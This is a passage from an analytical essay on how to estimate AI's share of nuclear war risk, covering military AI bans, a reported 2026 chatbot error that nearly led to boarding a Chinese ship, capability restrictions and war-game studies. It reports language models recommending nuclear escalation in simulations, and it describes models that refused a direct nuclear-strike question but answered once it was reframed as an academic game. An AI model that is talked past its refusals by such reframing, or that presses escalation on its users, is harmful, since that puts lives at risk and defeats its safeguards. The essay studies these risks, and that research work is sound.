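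Private intelligence is harder to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, says it identified American weapons and equipment in the Middle East before the war with Iran and exposed the refuelling patterns of carrier groups. MizarVision doesn't disclose its customers or the sources of its data. It has a reason to exaggerate, but if its claims are even partly true, a navy without any AI could learn a good deal by reading the company's website. The baseline therefore has to specify whether officers may buy or read analysis that others produced with AI. If they may, much of the danger to mobile launchers and ships could remain.

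AI could also shift power between countries through ordinary economic growth. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and AI helps one grow by 8% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years the first economy is about 60% larger than the second, and its government can buy about 60% more missiles and submarines while spending the same share of national income. None of these weapons needs to contain AI. The slower-growing country might therefore see war now as less dangerous than war later.

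### Whether the rivalry over AI would weaken

People fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI partly because of what its armed forces would do with the technology, so this fear ought to be weaker in a world where AI has no military uses. American officials say the country must not fall behind because it may one day have to fight China, according to the CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented a strategy meant to ensure that "we lead in military AI".

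Competition can also be intense without making war likely. In the 1980s American and Japanese companies competed fiercely in memory chips and cars, and politicians in Washington talked of economic ruin, but hardly anyone expected the two countries to go to war. The United States and Japan were allies, unlike the United States and China, so the example shows only that competition for technological leadership is not necessarily dangerous in itself.

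The main objection to this comparison is that a ban can be broken. A government with the best civilian models could install them in its military headquarters within weeks, because the same model that summarises contracts can summarise intelligence. The Pentagon has already adopted civilian AI openly. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, as saying that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department. The closest parallel is probably uranium enrichment. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so other governments worry about how quickly a country could build one, even if it has none and promises never to build one. A country's lead in civilian AI would cause similar worries.

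Some motives for the rivalry would remain even if the ban were unbreakable. Companies compete for customers, governments want growth and prestige, and a superintelligent system might give its owner power over other countries through finance or persuasion. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the two presidents left unresolved at their September meeting, and much of that competition is commercial.

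A ban on military AI would probably make the rivalry much less dangerous if everyone believed it would always hold, but only slightly less dangerous if people thought it might fail. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that wars over a lead in AI add 0.6 percentage points to the risk. If a fully trusted ban would remove two thirds of this, but there is only a one in four chance that governments would trust it, the expected reduction is 0.1 points. An analyst who assumes that military AI does not exist, and that everyone knows it never will, would credit the ban with a reduction of 0.4 points.

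### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what counts as military AI. CNN first reported it on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

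Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of how this happened. An analyst in Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence and came to the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look like ordinary analysis.

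This account rests on four anonymous people CNN describes as familiar with the episode. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to the Chinese state media article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer the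 news agency AFP either.

Dozens of repetitions don't make the story better supported, since they all go back to CNN. They can also introduce errors. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that a Special Operations Command analyst discovered the problem, but CNN reported that the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered the problem. The difference matters for estimating risk because, in CNN's version, the check came from outside the chain that had produced the mistake.

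Whether a ban on military AI would have prevented the incident depends on what the ban covers. A ban on particular products, such as autonomous weapons and targeting software, would not cover a general-purpose chatbot. A ban on particular uses could forbid AI in any analysis that might lead to the use of force. This would cover the question about the cargo, but perhaps not the second step, in which AI only put the findings into the usual format, though that step seems to have helped the mistake spread. A ban on particular users would be the clearest. If nobody in an armed force or intelligence service may use AI at work, both steps are forbidden, whoever made the chatbot.

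Such a ban would be extremely demanding. According to The Jerusalem Post, the US strategy of January aims to give three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading AI models at every classification level. Inspectors can't tell whether an analyst consulted a chatbot before writing a paragraph. A treaty that governments might sign would therefore probably exempt office software, and the ship incident could still happen under it. Launch-only and nuclear-only exclusions wouldn't have covered the incident either, because the analyst wasn't working in a nuclear command or warning system, even though the report was about nuclear components.

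An analyst should state whether "no military AI" also rules out general-purpose chatbots. This choice will hardly change her estimate if most of the added danger comes from software that finds submarines and launchers. But most of the risk she attributes to AI could depend on it if the danger comes mainly from thousands of small errors in intelligence reports.

### The Yinhe affair

The United States made a very similar mistake in 1993 without AI. That summer, American officials said they had intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. The Chinese government denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited at sea for weeks before it could dock. Inspectors searched its cargo in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The US government said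 it had acted in good faith and refused to apologise.

AI may well have caused the error of 2026. A person reading the same manifest might have identified the cargo correctly, or never have taken an interest in that ship. But this doesn't show that AI has made such errors more common. The same tools may have prevented other false reports, and the public wouldn't hear about those cases because no operation would have been planned that could leak. AI's share of the risk depends on how the rate of dangerous errors with military AI differs from the rate without it, and a single incident is very little evidence about either rate.

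These two affairs are weak evidence that chatbots have made such errors more common. Suppose they were the only ones in the 33 years since 1993, and that military analysts used chatbots only in the last three. The rate would be one error in thirty years without chatbots and one in three years with them, a tenfold rise. But even if the rate had never changed, and each error had been equally likely to fall in any year, there would be a 17% chance of at least one in the last three years. The record is also incomplete, because governments keep most such mistakes secret, and it may be skewed, because journalists are now especially interested in those that involve AI. A war in the Middle East gives the US Navy more reason to stop ships there, with or without chatbots.

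The number of reports also matters. If analysts with AI write three times as many reports and each is half as likely to be wrong, the number of false reports rises by 50%. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this increase and find that AI helps.

Uncertainty about the rate makes AI's share of the risk uncertain too. Suppose that without AI a false report leads to a planned boarding of a Chinese ship once every ten years, and that each such plan has a one in 2,000 chance of ending in nuclear war. The 2026 incident is compatible with AI raising the rate to one every two years or to only one every eight years. At the higher rate, there are eight extra plans in twenty years, which add 0.4 percentage points, or 8% of a total risk of 5%. At the lower rate, there is on average half an extra plan, and AI's share through this route is 0.5%.

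For the incident to lead to human extinction, as Biddle writes it could have, the boarding would have had to go ahead, the two navies would have had to fight, the fight would have had to become nuclear, and the nuclear war would have had to be far worse than most nuclear wars would be. The *Yinhe* affair left one government angry and the other embarrassed. Biddle is right, however, that the chatbot's mistake happened under direct human supervision, which is more useful for choosing a baseline. People asked the question, passed on the answer, and ordered the preparations.

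### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states. According to SIPRI, just over half of these nine states have explicitly said they intend to keep such decisions under human control.

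A commitment of this kind amounts to launch-only exclusion at most. The decision to launch comes after many other steps. Satellites and radars collect data, software separates missiles from other objects, officers judge whether an attack is real, and a staff prepares a list of responses. A president then has a few minutes to choose one. If AI does all the earlier work and the president makes the choice, a human has still controlled the decision, so the commitment has been kept. The Arms Control Association warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits the more creative ones.

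In the earlier example, nuclear-only exclusion lowers the risk by 0.4 points more than launch-only exclusion. Those points might come from an 8% chance over twenty years that an AI tool raises a false alarm serious enough to reach a president, and a 5% chance that the president then fires. Human control over the launch doesn't reduce this risk, because the 5% is already the chance that a human makes the wrong decision. The commitment prevents only wars in which no human would have made the decision. A minister who wants to know what the commitment is worth should therefore get the 2% figure, because the 20% figure for full exclusion would badly mislead them.

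Some promises go a little further. In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. Those actions include warning of an attack. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which calls for human control over these systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. Both texts fall well short of nuclear-only exclusion because neither bans AI from these systems. The Assembly's resolutions also aren't binding. The Arms Control Association says governments have no agreed definition of keeping a "human in the loop" and no way to hold each other to it.

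Governments are also negotiating over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human decisions. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 committed to developing rules for such weapons by 2028. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Still, 163 states have backed a UN resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Strict rules could block some of the routes to nuclear war through conventional war that nuclear-only exclusion leaves open. They would not cover AI in warning centres or an analyst's chatbot,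 so estimating their effect requires a separate baseline that removes only some of the AI that full exclusion removes.

The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in September on human involvement in military decisions is broader, since it also covers conventional forces. But it doesn't require removing the AI, and humans were already involved at every step of the ship incident. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The AI channel removes no AI, so none of the three exclusions can measure its value. It would give Beijing a quick way to tell Washington what a suspicious ship was carrying, though when Beijing did so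 in 1993, Washington didn't believe it until the inspectors had looked.

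## Comparing with AI that lacks particular capabilities

A government that finds a ban on all military AI too demanding may prefer to restrict one capability. The comparison world then has AI everywhere it is today, including in military headquarters and intelligence services, but no AI system has that capability.

### Removing one capability

The analyst first defines a capability narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether a given system has it. "Surveillance" is too broad, but "finding a missile submarine at sea and following it for a week" is narrow enough. She then supposes that from today no AI system can do this, but that AI is otherwise unchanged, so the same models still write code and translate cables. She has to consider what armed forces would use instead before she can estimate P₂, the risk in this world, and calculate the avoidable share.

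Substitutes for an AI capability can greatly change its estimated share of the risk. Suppose that AI tracking of submarines accounts for half a percentage point of a 5% risk of nuclear war over twenty years. If nothing could replace it, its share would be 10%. If sonar, older satellites and human analysts would restore 40% of that half point, removing the AI would lower the risk by only 0.3 points, and its share would be 6%.

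Lists of dangerous technologies usually don't separate developments that overlap. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred gave quick ratings to many developments. They rated better detection of nuclear launchers and better cyberattack capabilities as medium to high importance, and more AI in nuclear command and warning systems as medium. "Advances in AI capabilities" has its own row, also rated medium to high, even though better AI would help improve both detection and cyberattacks. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which capabilities to examine first, but they can't be used as shares of the risk, because the same danger may appear in several rows.

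### Finding and tracking retaliatory forces

A disarming strike would destroy so many of an enemy's nuclear weapons that the enemy could not answer in kind. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to manage at the same time. Its weapons would have to arrive, or the victim's sensors would have to fail, before the victim could launch on warning (fire while the incoming missiles are still in the air). It would have to find and destroy every missile submarine at sea and every mobile launcher on land. It would need almost direct hits on hardened silos, and a missile defence that could stop whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons, knowing that the fallout might kill tens of millions of people.

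Pimpale expects AI to help most with the submarines, the missile defence and the taboo. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites with lasers might spot a stationary one up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarine. The radar satellites would also find mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could catch the surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut the death toll to tens of thousands and make the attack easier to contemplate.

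Little of this depends on software that detects submarines in sensor data. In Pimpale's account, AI matters mainly because it makes engineering cheap, so that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could afford all these satellites, drones and interceptors. An analyst who removes only the software that analyzes the images therefore leaves much of the danger. If she also removes AI's ability to design satellites, she is removing a large part of engineering rather than a single capability.

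Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, but the accounts of two rocket companies that he cites only partly support this. The companies spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, another 21% or 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become roughly 70% to 80% cheaper. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that much of the price of components is itself engineering and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. However, people would still have to do physical work such as welding the tanks, because his forecast assumes no progress in robotics.

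The threatened country can respond by building more silos, submarines and launchers. This works as long as each new weapon costs less to build than to neutralise. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the threatened country can easily keep up with its rival. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, it no longer can. The threatened country could also sabotage its rival's AI programme, which might start the war it fears, or propose a treaty, which the rival, being ahead, would have little reason to sign.

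Pimpale says less about hiding. Submarines can stay under ice or in waters their own navy protects, and launcher crews can use tunnels and inflatable decoys. These methods are old and fairly cheap. A country can also keep its forces on higher alert, but this makes false alarms more dangerous. Much of the risk from tracking probably comes through reactions like this. Pimpale expects governments to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believe that AI may weaken their deterrent, even if nobody can yet find a submarine. The analyst should therefore say whether governments in her comparison world know that AI tracking is impossible. If they don't, P₂ will be closer to P₁.

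Older tools would do part of the work. During the Cold War the US Navy followed Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, and photo interpreters searched satellite film for missile launchers. They were slow, however, and speed counts for a great deal against a launcher that can drive away. Suppose it drives at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive. If software finds the launcher in a satellite image within five minutes, the launcher can be at most 12.5 kilometres away when the missile lands, somewhere in an area of about 490 square kilometres. If human analysts need half an hour, the area is about 3,500 square kilometres. With warheads that destroy any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker needs about 17 per launcher in the first case and 123 in the second. (Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real numbers would be lower.)

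An attacker with 2,000 warheads could then cover about 115 launchers with the AI and 16 without it. Removing the AI makes little difference against a country with a dozen launchers, which the attacker could cover anyway, or one with 500, which it couldn't fully cover even with the AI. The capability matters most against countries in between, so an analyst should estimate its effect separately for each pair of rivals.

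A disarming strike has to meet every requirement, so removing a capability needed for any one of them may prevent it. The shares of risk attributed to AI for tracking submarines, AI for tracking launchers and AI for missile defence therefore overlap, and adding them up would overstate how much restricting all three could reduce the risk.

### Cyber operations against command and warning systems

Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could simply take over a nuclear warning system by hacking it. He expects AI that finds flaws in software to help attackers confuse or delay such a system, or make its operators trust it less. Distrust could lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. An officer who doubts his screens is more likely to dismiss a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983. But a government that expects to lose contact with its forces in a war may permit commanders to fire without further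 orders.

Human hackers would do much of the same hacking without AI. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran that were not connected to the internet. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which had skilled people and plenty of time. Great powers would still have both in a world without AI hacking. AI hacking probably makes more difference to smaller states and criminal groups, which could not otherwise attempt such an operation.

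AI that finds security flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, so an analyst has to say whether the comparison world takes this AI away from attackers alone or from defenders too. Suppose that without AI the chance of a serious intrusion into some country's nuclear systems would be 2% over twenty years. AI triples that chance by helping attackers and halves it by helping defenders, which makes it 3%. If one intrusion in twenty leads to nuclear war, intrusions contribute 0.15 percentage points to a total risk of, say, 5%. Taking AI away from both sides lowers the chance of an intrusion to 2% and the risk of war by 0.05 points, so AI's share of the total is 1%. Taking it away only from attackers lowers the chance of an intrusion to 1% and the risk of war by 0.1 points, so the share is 2%. The second world is safer, but it is hard to see how anyone could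 bring it about, since attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws.

### Readiness to recommend escalation

A model's tendencies can matter as much as its capabilities. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that no one is giving chatbots control of missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists. An analyst can therefore construct a comparison world by removing the models' readiness to recommend escalation. In that world, officers consult models that have as much knowledge as today's but recommend force no more often than human advisers would.

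Most of the evidence comes from war games in which language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), five models in that study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for their nations, and another model worked out the consequences. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

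The best-known result is much more alarming. News reports have said that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, a figure from Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

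The 95% is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side reached 450 or more. But two of the options above 450 are threats. At 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strike and gives a last warning. Payne doesn't say whether he left out games that passed 450 only through a threat. He mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the figure for actual use would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

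The paper also gives a second 95% figure, for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) has the signalling figure in its headline and the figure for nuclear use in a quotation from Payne, so readers could easily mistake them for the same result.

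Nuclear use also looks more frequent when counted by game than by choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, notes that even the most aggressive model chose a limited nuclear strike or something more severe in at most 11% of its actions. A low rate per choice is compatible with a high rate per game because an average game had about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice had independently had a 10% chance of reaching 450, at least one player would have reached it in 96% of games.

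The rules also pushed the players to escalate. A side gained territory by choosing a more violent action than its opponent, and in one scenario both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Once a player had reached the level of nuclear signalling, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing each action with a more violent one, never a milder one, to simulate an accident. The critique counts 46 of these accidents, and they produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those cases and several limited strikes in the other.

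Deadlines had a large effect too. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. This is perhaps the most worrying result, although under these rules a player who conceded would usually have lost more territory.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and got a different result from Payne's. In two versions of the game, the players found a way out of the crisis. In the third, one side was told to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid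 I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the training texts, which contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down.

The choice of comparison world depends partly on where the tendency to escalate comes from. If it comes from training texts, developers could try to train it away, and Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. If it comes from the goal the model is given, even a model with no such tendency of its own would escalate whenever an officer told it to win, so there would be little in the model to remove.

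*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended what a government should do. Each model answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in less than 2%.

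Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in this test, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 450 in 86% of its games in Payne's study. The newer model may be more restrained, but most of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's players had to win a long contest while the benchmark asks for a single recommendation. The benchmark results also varied with the country being advised. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. Jensen and colleagues report that in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An analyst who wants to remove the tendency to escalate would therefore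 first have to specify the model, question and language.

### The missing human players

None of these results gives an AI-attributable share, because they show what models do and not what people would do in their place. Let m be how often a model recommends a nuclear threat in some kind of crisis, and h how often human advisers would recommend one in the same crisis. If leaders follow the model's advice instead of their advisers' in a fraction u of cases, the model changes the frequency of threats by

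u × (m − h)

The Chinese model GLM had the highest rate in the benchmark, choosing nuclear threats or use in 23% of scenarios. Suppose that leaders follow its advice one time in five. If human experts would choose a nuclear option in 10% of the same scenarios, the model raises the rate by 2.6 percentage points, but if they would do so in 30%, it lowers the rate by 1.4 points. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them, so we don't know whether the model raises or lowers the rate. To estimate the risk of war, the analyst would also need to know how often such crises occur and how often a threat leads to war.

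History is a poor guide to h. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders don't play under Payne's rules. League and Dawson point out that war games give human players a strong bias towards action, so people might have reached 450 in many of his games too.

One study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), had people and models play the same game. The human players were 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separately, each simulating whole teams of experts.

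GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were less like people. In the first move, all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon choose targets automatically, so the difference wasn't simply greater aggression. The simulated experts hardly ever disagreed with one another. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

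One result comes close to measuring m − h. Human teams that had taken a de-escalatory action in the first move still took an aggressive one in the second move 65% of the time. The figure was 86% for GPT-4o, 21 points higher, and 73% for GPT-4, whose range of uncertainty overlaps widely with the human one. These results are weak evidence about nuclear war risk because the game had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues note. The models are also long out of date, and Lamparth and colleagues had asked them to imitate a team of people rather than give advice.

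Lamparth and colleagues mention that when the US military first replaced human players with computer models, decades ago, the games became more "rational" but involved more nuclear use. Those programs followed rules that people had written, so the comparison world should also include some of the danger from machine advice.

Two other studies include people but don't let us estimate h. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports that both his simulations and his exercises with human players found that leaders would use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, but he gives no rates for either. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people faced an AI opponent in a crisis near Svalbard, but the people and the AI had different roles, so their choices aren't comparable.

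Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by giving the benchmark's scenarios to several hundred officials and officers, some with a model's advice and some without. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of the advice, so there would be no need to estimate u.

### Abilities that come together

A more basic objection to removing a single capability is that the remaining AI may be impossible to build. General-purpose models gain many abilities together. Pimpale notes that AI has improved at roughly the same rate in many fields, and some abilities are nearly the same. To find a flaw that lets an attacker into a system, a model has to read code, work out what the programmer intended and test a guess about where the code fails. Programmers do the same when they look for ordinary bugs. Software that finds submarine wakes in radar images also has a lot in common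 with software that finds oil slicks or illegal fishing boats.

A comparison world that couldn't exist can still be useful for measuring how large a cause is, as with the BRCA1 mutation, but a government can't use it to estimate what a restriction would achieve. To estimate that, the analyst should remove the smallest set of abilities that someone could actually leave out, and count all the effects of losing them. If a model that can't hack also can't repair software, the comparison world contains more unrepaired flaws, and human hackers will find some of them.

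Developers can, however, try to weaken one ability while keeping most of the others, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data. Suppose a company's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model scores 80% with this filtering but would have scored 90% without it. Filtering then removes 10 points of a 60-point improvement, or a sixth.

Such a result would be a good answer to the claim that abilities come only as a package, but most of the new skill at hacking would remain. If the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people could also restore the missing part by training the model further on the missing material. Attackers could also use a different model whose developer filtered nothing, which is another form of substitution.

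Safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests have similar limits. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, declined to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models he tested took part. An officer who wanted an answer could presumably frame the question the same way.

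The realistic comparison is therefore with AI that is somewhat worse at one thing. If removing AI hacking completely would lower the risk of nuclear war by 2%, and danger rose in proportion to test scores, cutting every new model's score from 90% to 80% would lower the risk by about 0.2%. But danger may not rise in proportion. If the last few points on the test represent the hardest targets, and nuclear systems are among them, filtering could lower the risk by much more.

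### Limits on one capability

When a capability accounts for a large avoidable share of the risk, governments have a good reason to limit it, provided the estimate assumed a limit they could achieve. For tracking, Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap the number of satellites or interceptors, or the computing power that armed forces use for research. Inspectors can count satellites far more easily than they can test what a model can do. For hacking, the limits would have to apply to developers, through filtering, safeguards or restrictions on who may use the strongest models. If advice is the problem, headquarters could require human advisers to write down their own recommendations before anyone consults a model.

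If a capability accounts for only a small share of the risk, that is a reason to look at other causes, but AI as a whole may still account for a large share. Suppose an attacker could track a country's submarines equally well with AI in its satellites or AI in its underwater drones. Removing either one alone wouldn't change the risk, so each would have a share of zero, like the two faulty warning systems that could each start the same war. A ministry that tests capabilities one at a time should therefore also test removing both capabilities in any pair that could replace each other.

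## Getting estimates for a world nobody can observe

An analyst can't find P₁ or P₀ by counting wars, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and the baseline world doesn't exist. Both numbers have to come from judgement. Several surveys have collected such judgements, nearly all about the actual world.

### Forecasts for the actual world

The largest survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle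 half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%. The researchers have since written an article on the study with the same medians, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*.

Participants gave these forecasts in the spring of 2024, so the experts' 5% covers almost 21 years and corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 0.25%. An analyst working in December 2026 who assumes the same hazard would use 4.4% for the remaining 18 years. Both percentages leave out smaller nuclear wars, such as an exchange that kills two million people.

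It is hard to say which group to trust. Superforecasters have beaten experts before, but mostly on questions about the next one to six months. Williams and colleagues also had everyone predict the experts' median answers, but this test doesn't settle much. The superforecasters came closer than the experts did on the chance of a catastrophe. The third of the experts who did worst on that question had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the third who did best. The highest forecasts may come from people with poor judgement, or those people may have done badly because their views are unusual and people tend to assume that others think as they do. The experts who best predicted their colleagues' views on events before 2030 also tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

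The disagreement matters less for AI's share of the risk than for the number of percentage points AI adds. If an expert thinks the risk would fall from 5% to 3% without AI, and a superforecaster thinks it would fall from 1% to 0.6%, the share is 40% for both. But P₁ and P₀ must come from the same people. An analyst who took 5% from the experts for the actual world and 1% from the superforecasters for a world without AI would get a share of 80%, even if neither group thought AI made any difference.

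Williams and colleagues recruited very few people from Russia, China or Korea, and most of their experts worked at universities and think tanks. Few participants are therefore likely to have known first-hand how the Russian or Chinese armed forces plan to use AI.

### How events and policies change the forecasts

Williams and colleagues also asked what would make participants change their forecasts. The first of their two surveys listed events that might happen before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, then forecast the risk of a nuclear catastrophe with and without it. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of a catastrophe by 2.3. For somebody who starts at 5%, the risk with an invasion is 11.5%. The two conditional forecasts must average 5% when weighted by the chance of each outcome, so the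 risk without an invasion is 2.8%. If "no invasion" were the baseline, the invasion would account for 43% of the original 5% risk.

The researchers warn against reading these changes as causal effects. Someone who learned that China had invaded Taiwan might also conclude that China's leaders were more willing to take risks than she had thought, and this would raise her forecast whatever effect the invasion itself had on the risk.

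In the second survey, participants judged policies, and the researchers told them to count only what a policy would cause. Their example was an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, which might lower a forecast because fewer weapons would be available, or because signing it would show that relations had improved. Participants were to count only the first reason.

One of these policies concerns AI. The five nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council would develop a common way to assess the risks of AI models in nuclear command and warning systems, and would then agree not to use AI there in high-risk ways. The median expert thought this would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought it would lower it by 7%. About a fifth of the experts expected no effect, and nobody expected the risk to rise. (The first survey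 touched on AI as well, with a question about whether every declared nuclear state would promise to keep humans in control of launches.)

The 20% and 7% are avoidable shares, and they are the closest this study comes to measuring AI's share of nuclear risk. But they come from comparing the actual world with one that has a partial ban. The ban would allow low-risk uses of AI in nuclear systems and would not bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. It would therefore remove less AI than nuclear-only exclusion would, and far less than eliminating advanced AI altogether.

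A 20% reduction seems high for such a limited ban. The experts judged six general policies, including this one. Their median estimates for the individual policies add up to a 94% reduction in risk, but the median expert thought all six together would only halve it. Part of the gap is overlap, because two policies can prevent the same war. People who consider one policy at a time may also overestimate each one's effect. The superforecasters' estimates for the individual policies add up to 43%, close to the 42% they expected from all six together.

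Medians can also mislead when an analyst combines them. A 20% reduction from 5% would be one percentage point, but experts' median reduction for the AI policy was only half a point. Both figures are correct, because the median for each quantity can come from a different person. To avoid this problem, the analyst should keep each participant's two probabilities together and use average probabilities instead of medians. High forecasts affect an average more than a median, so she should also report how widely the answers vary.

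### Submarines that are easier to find

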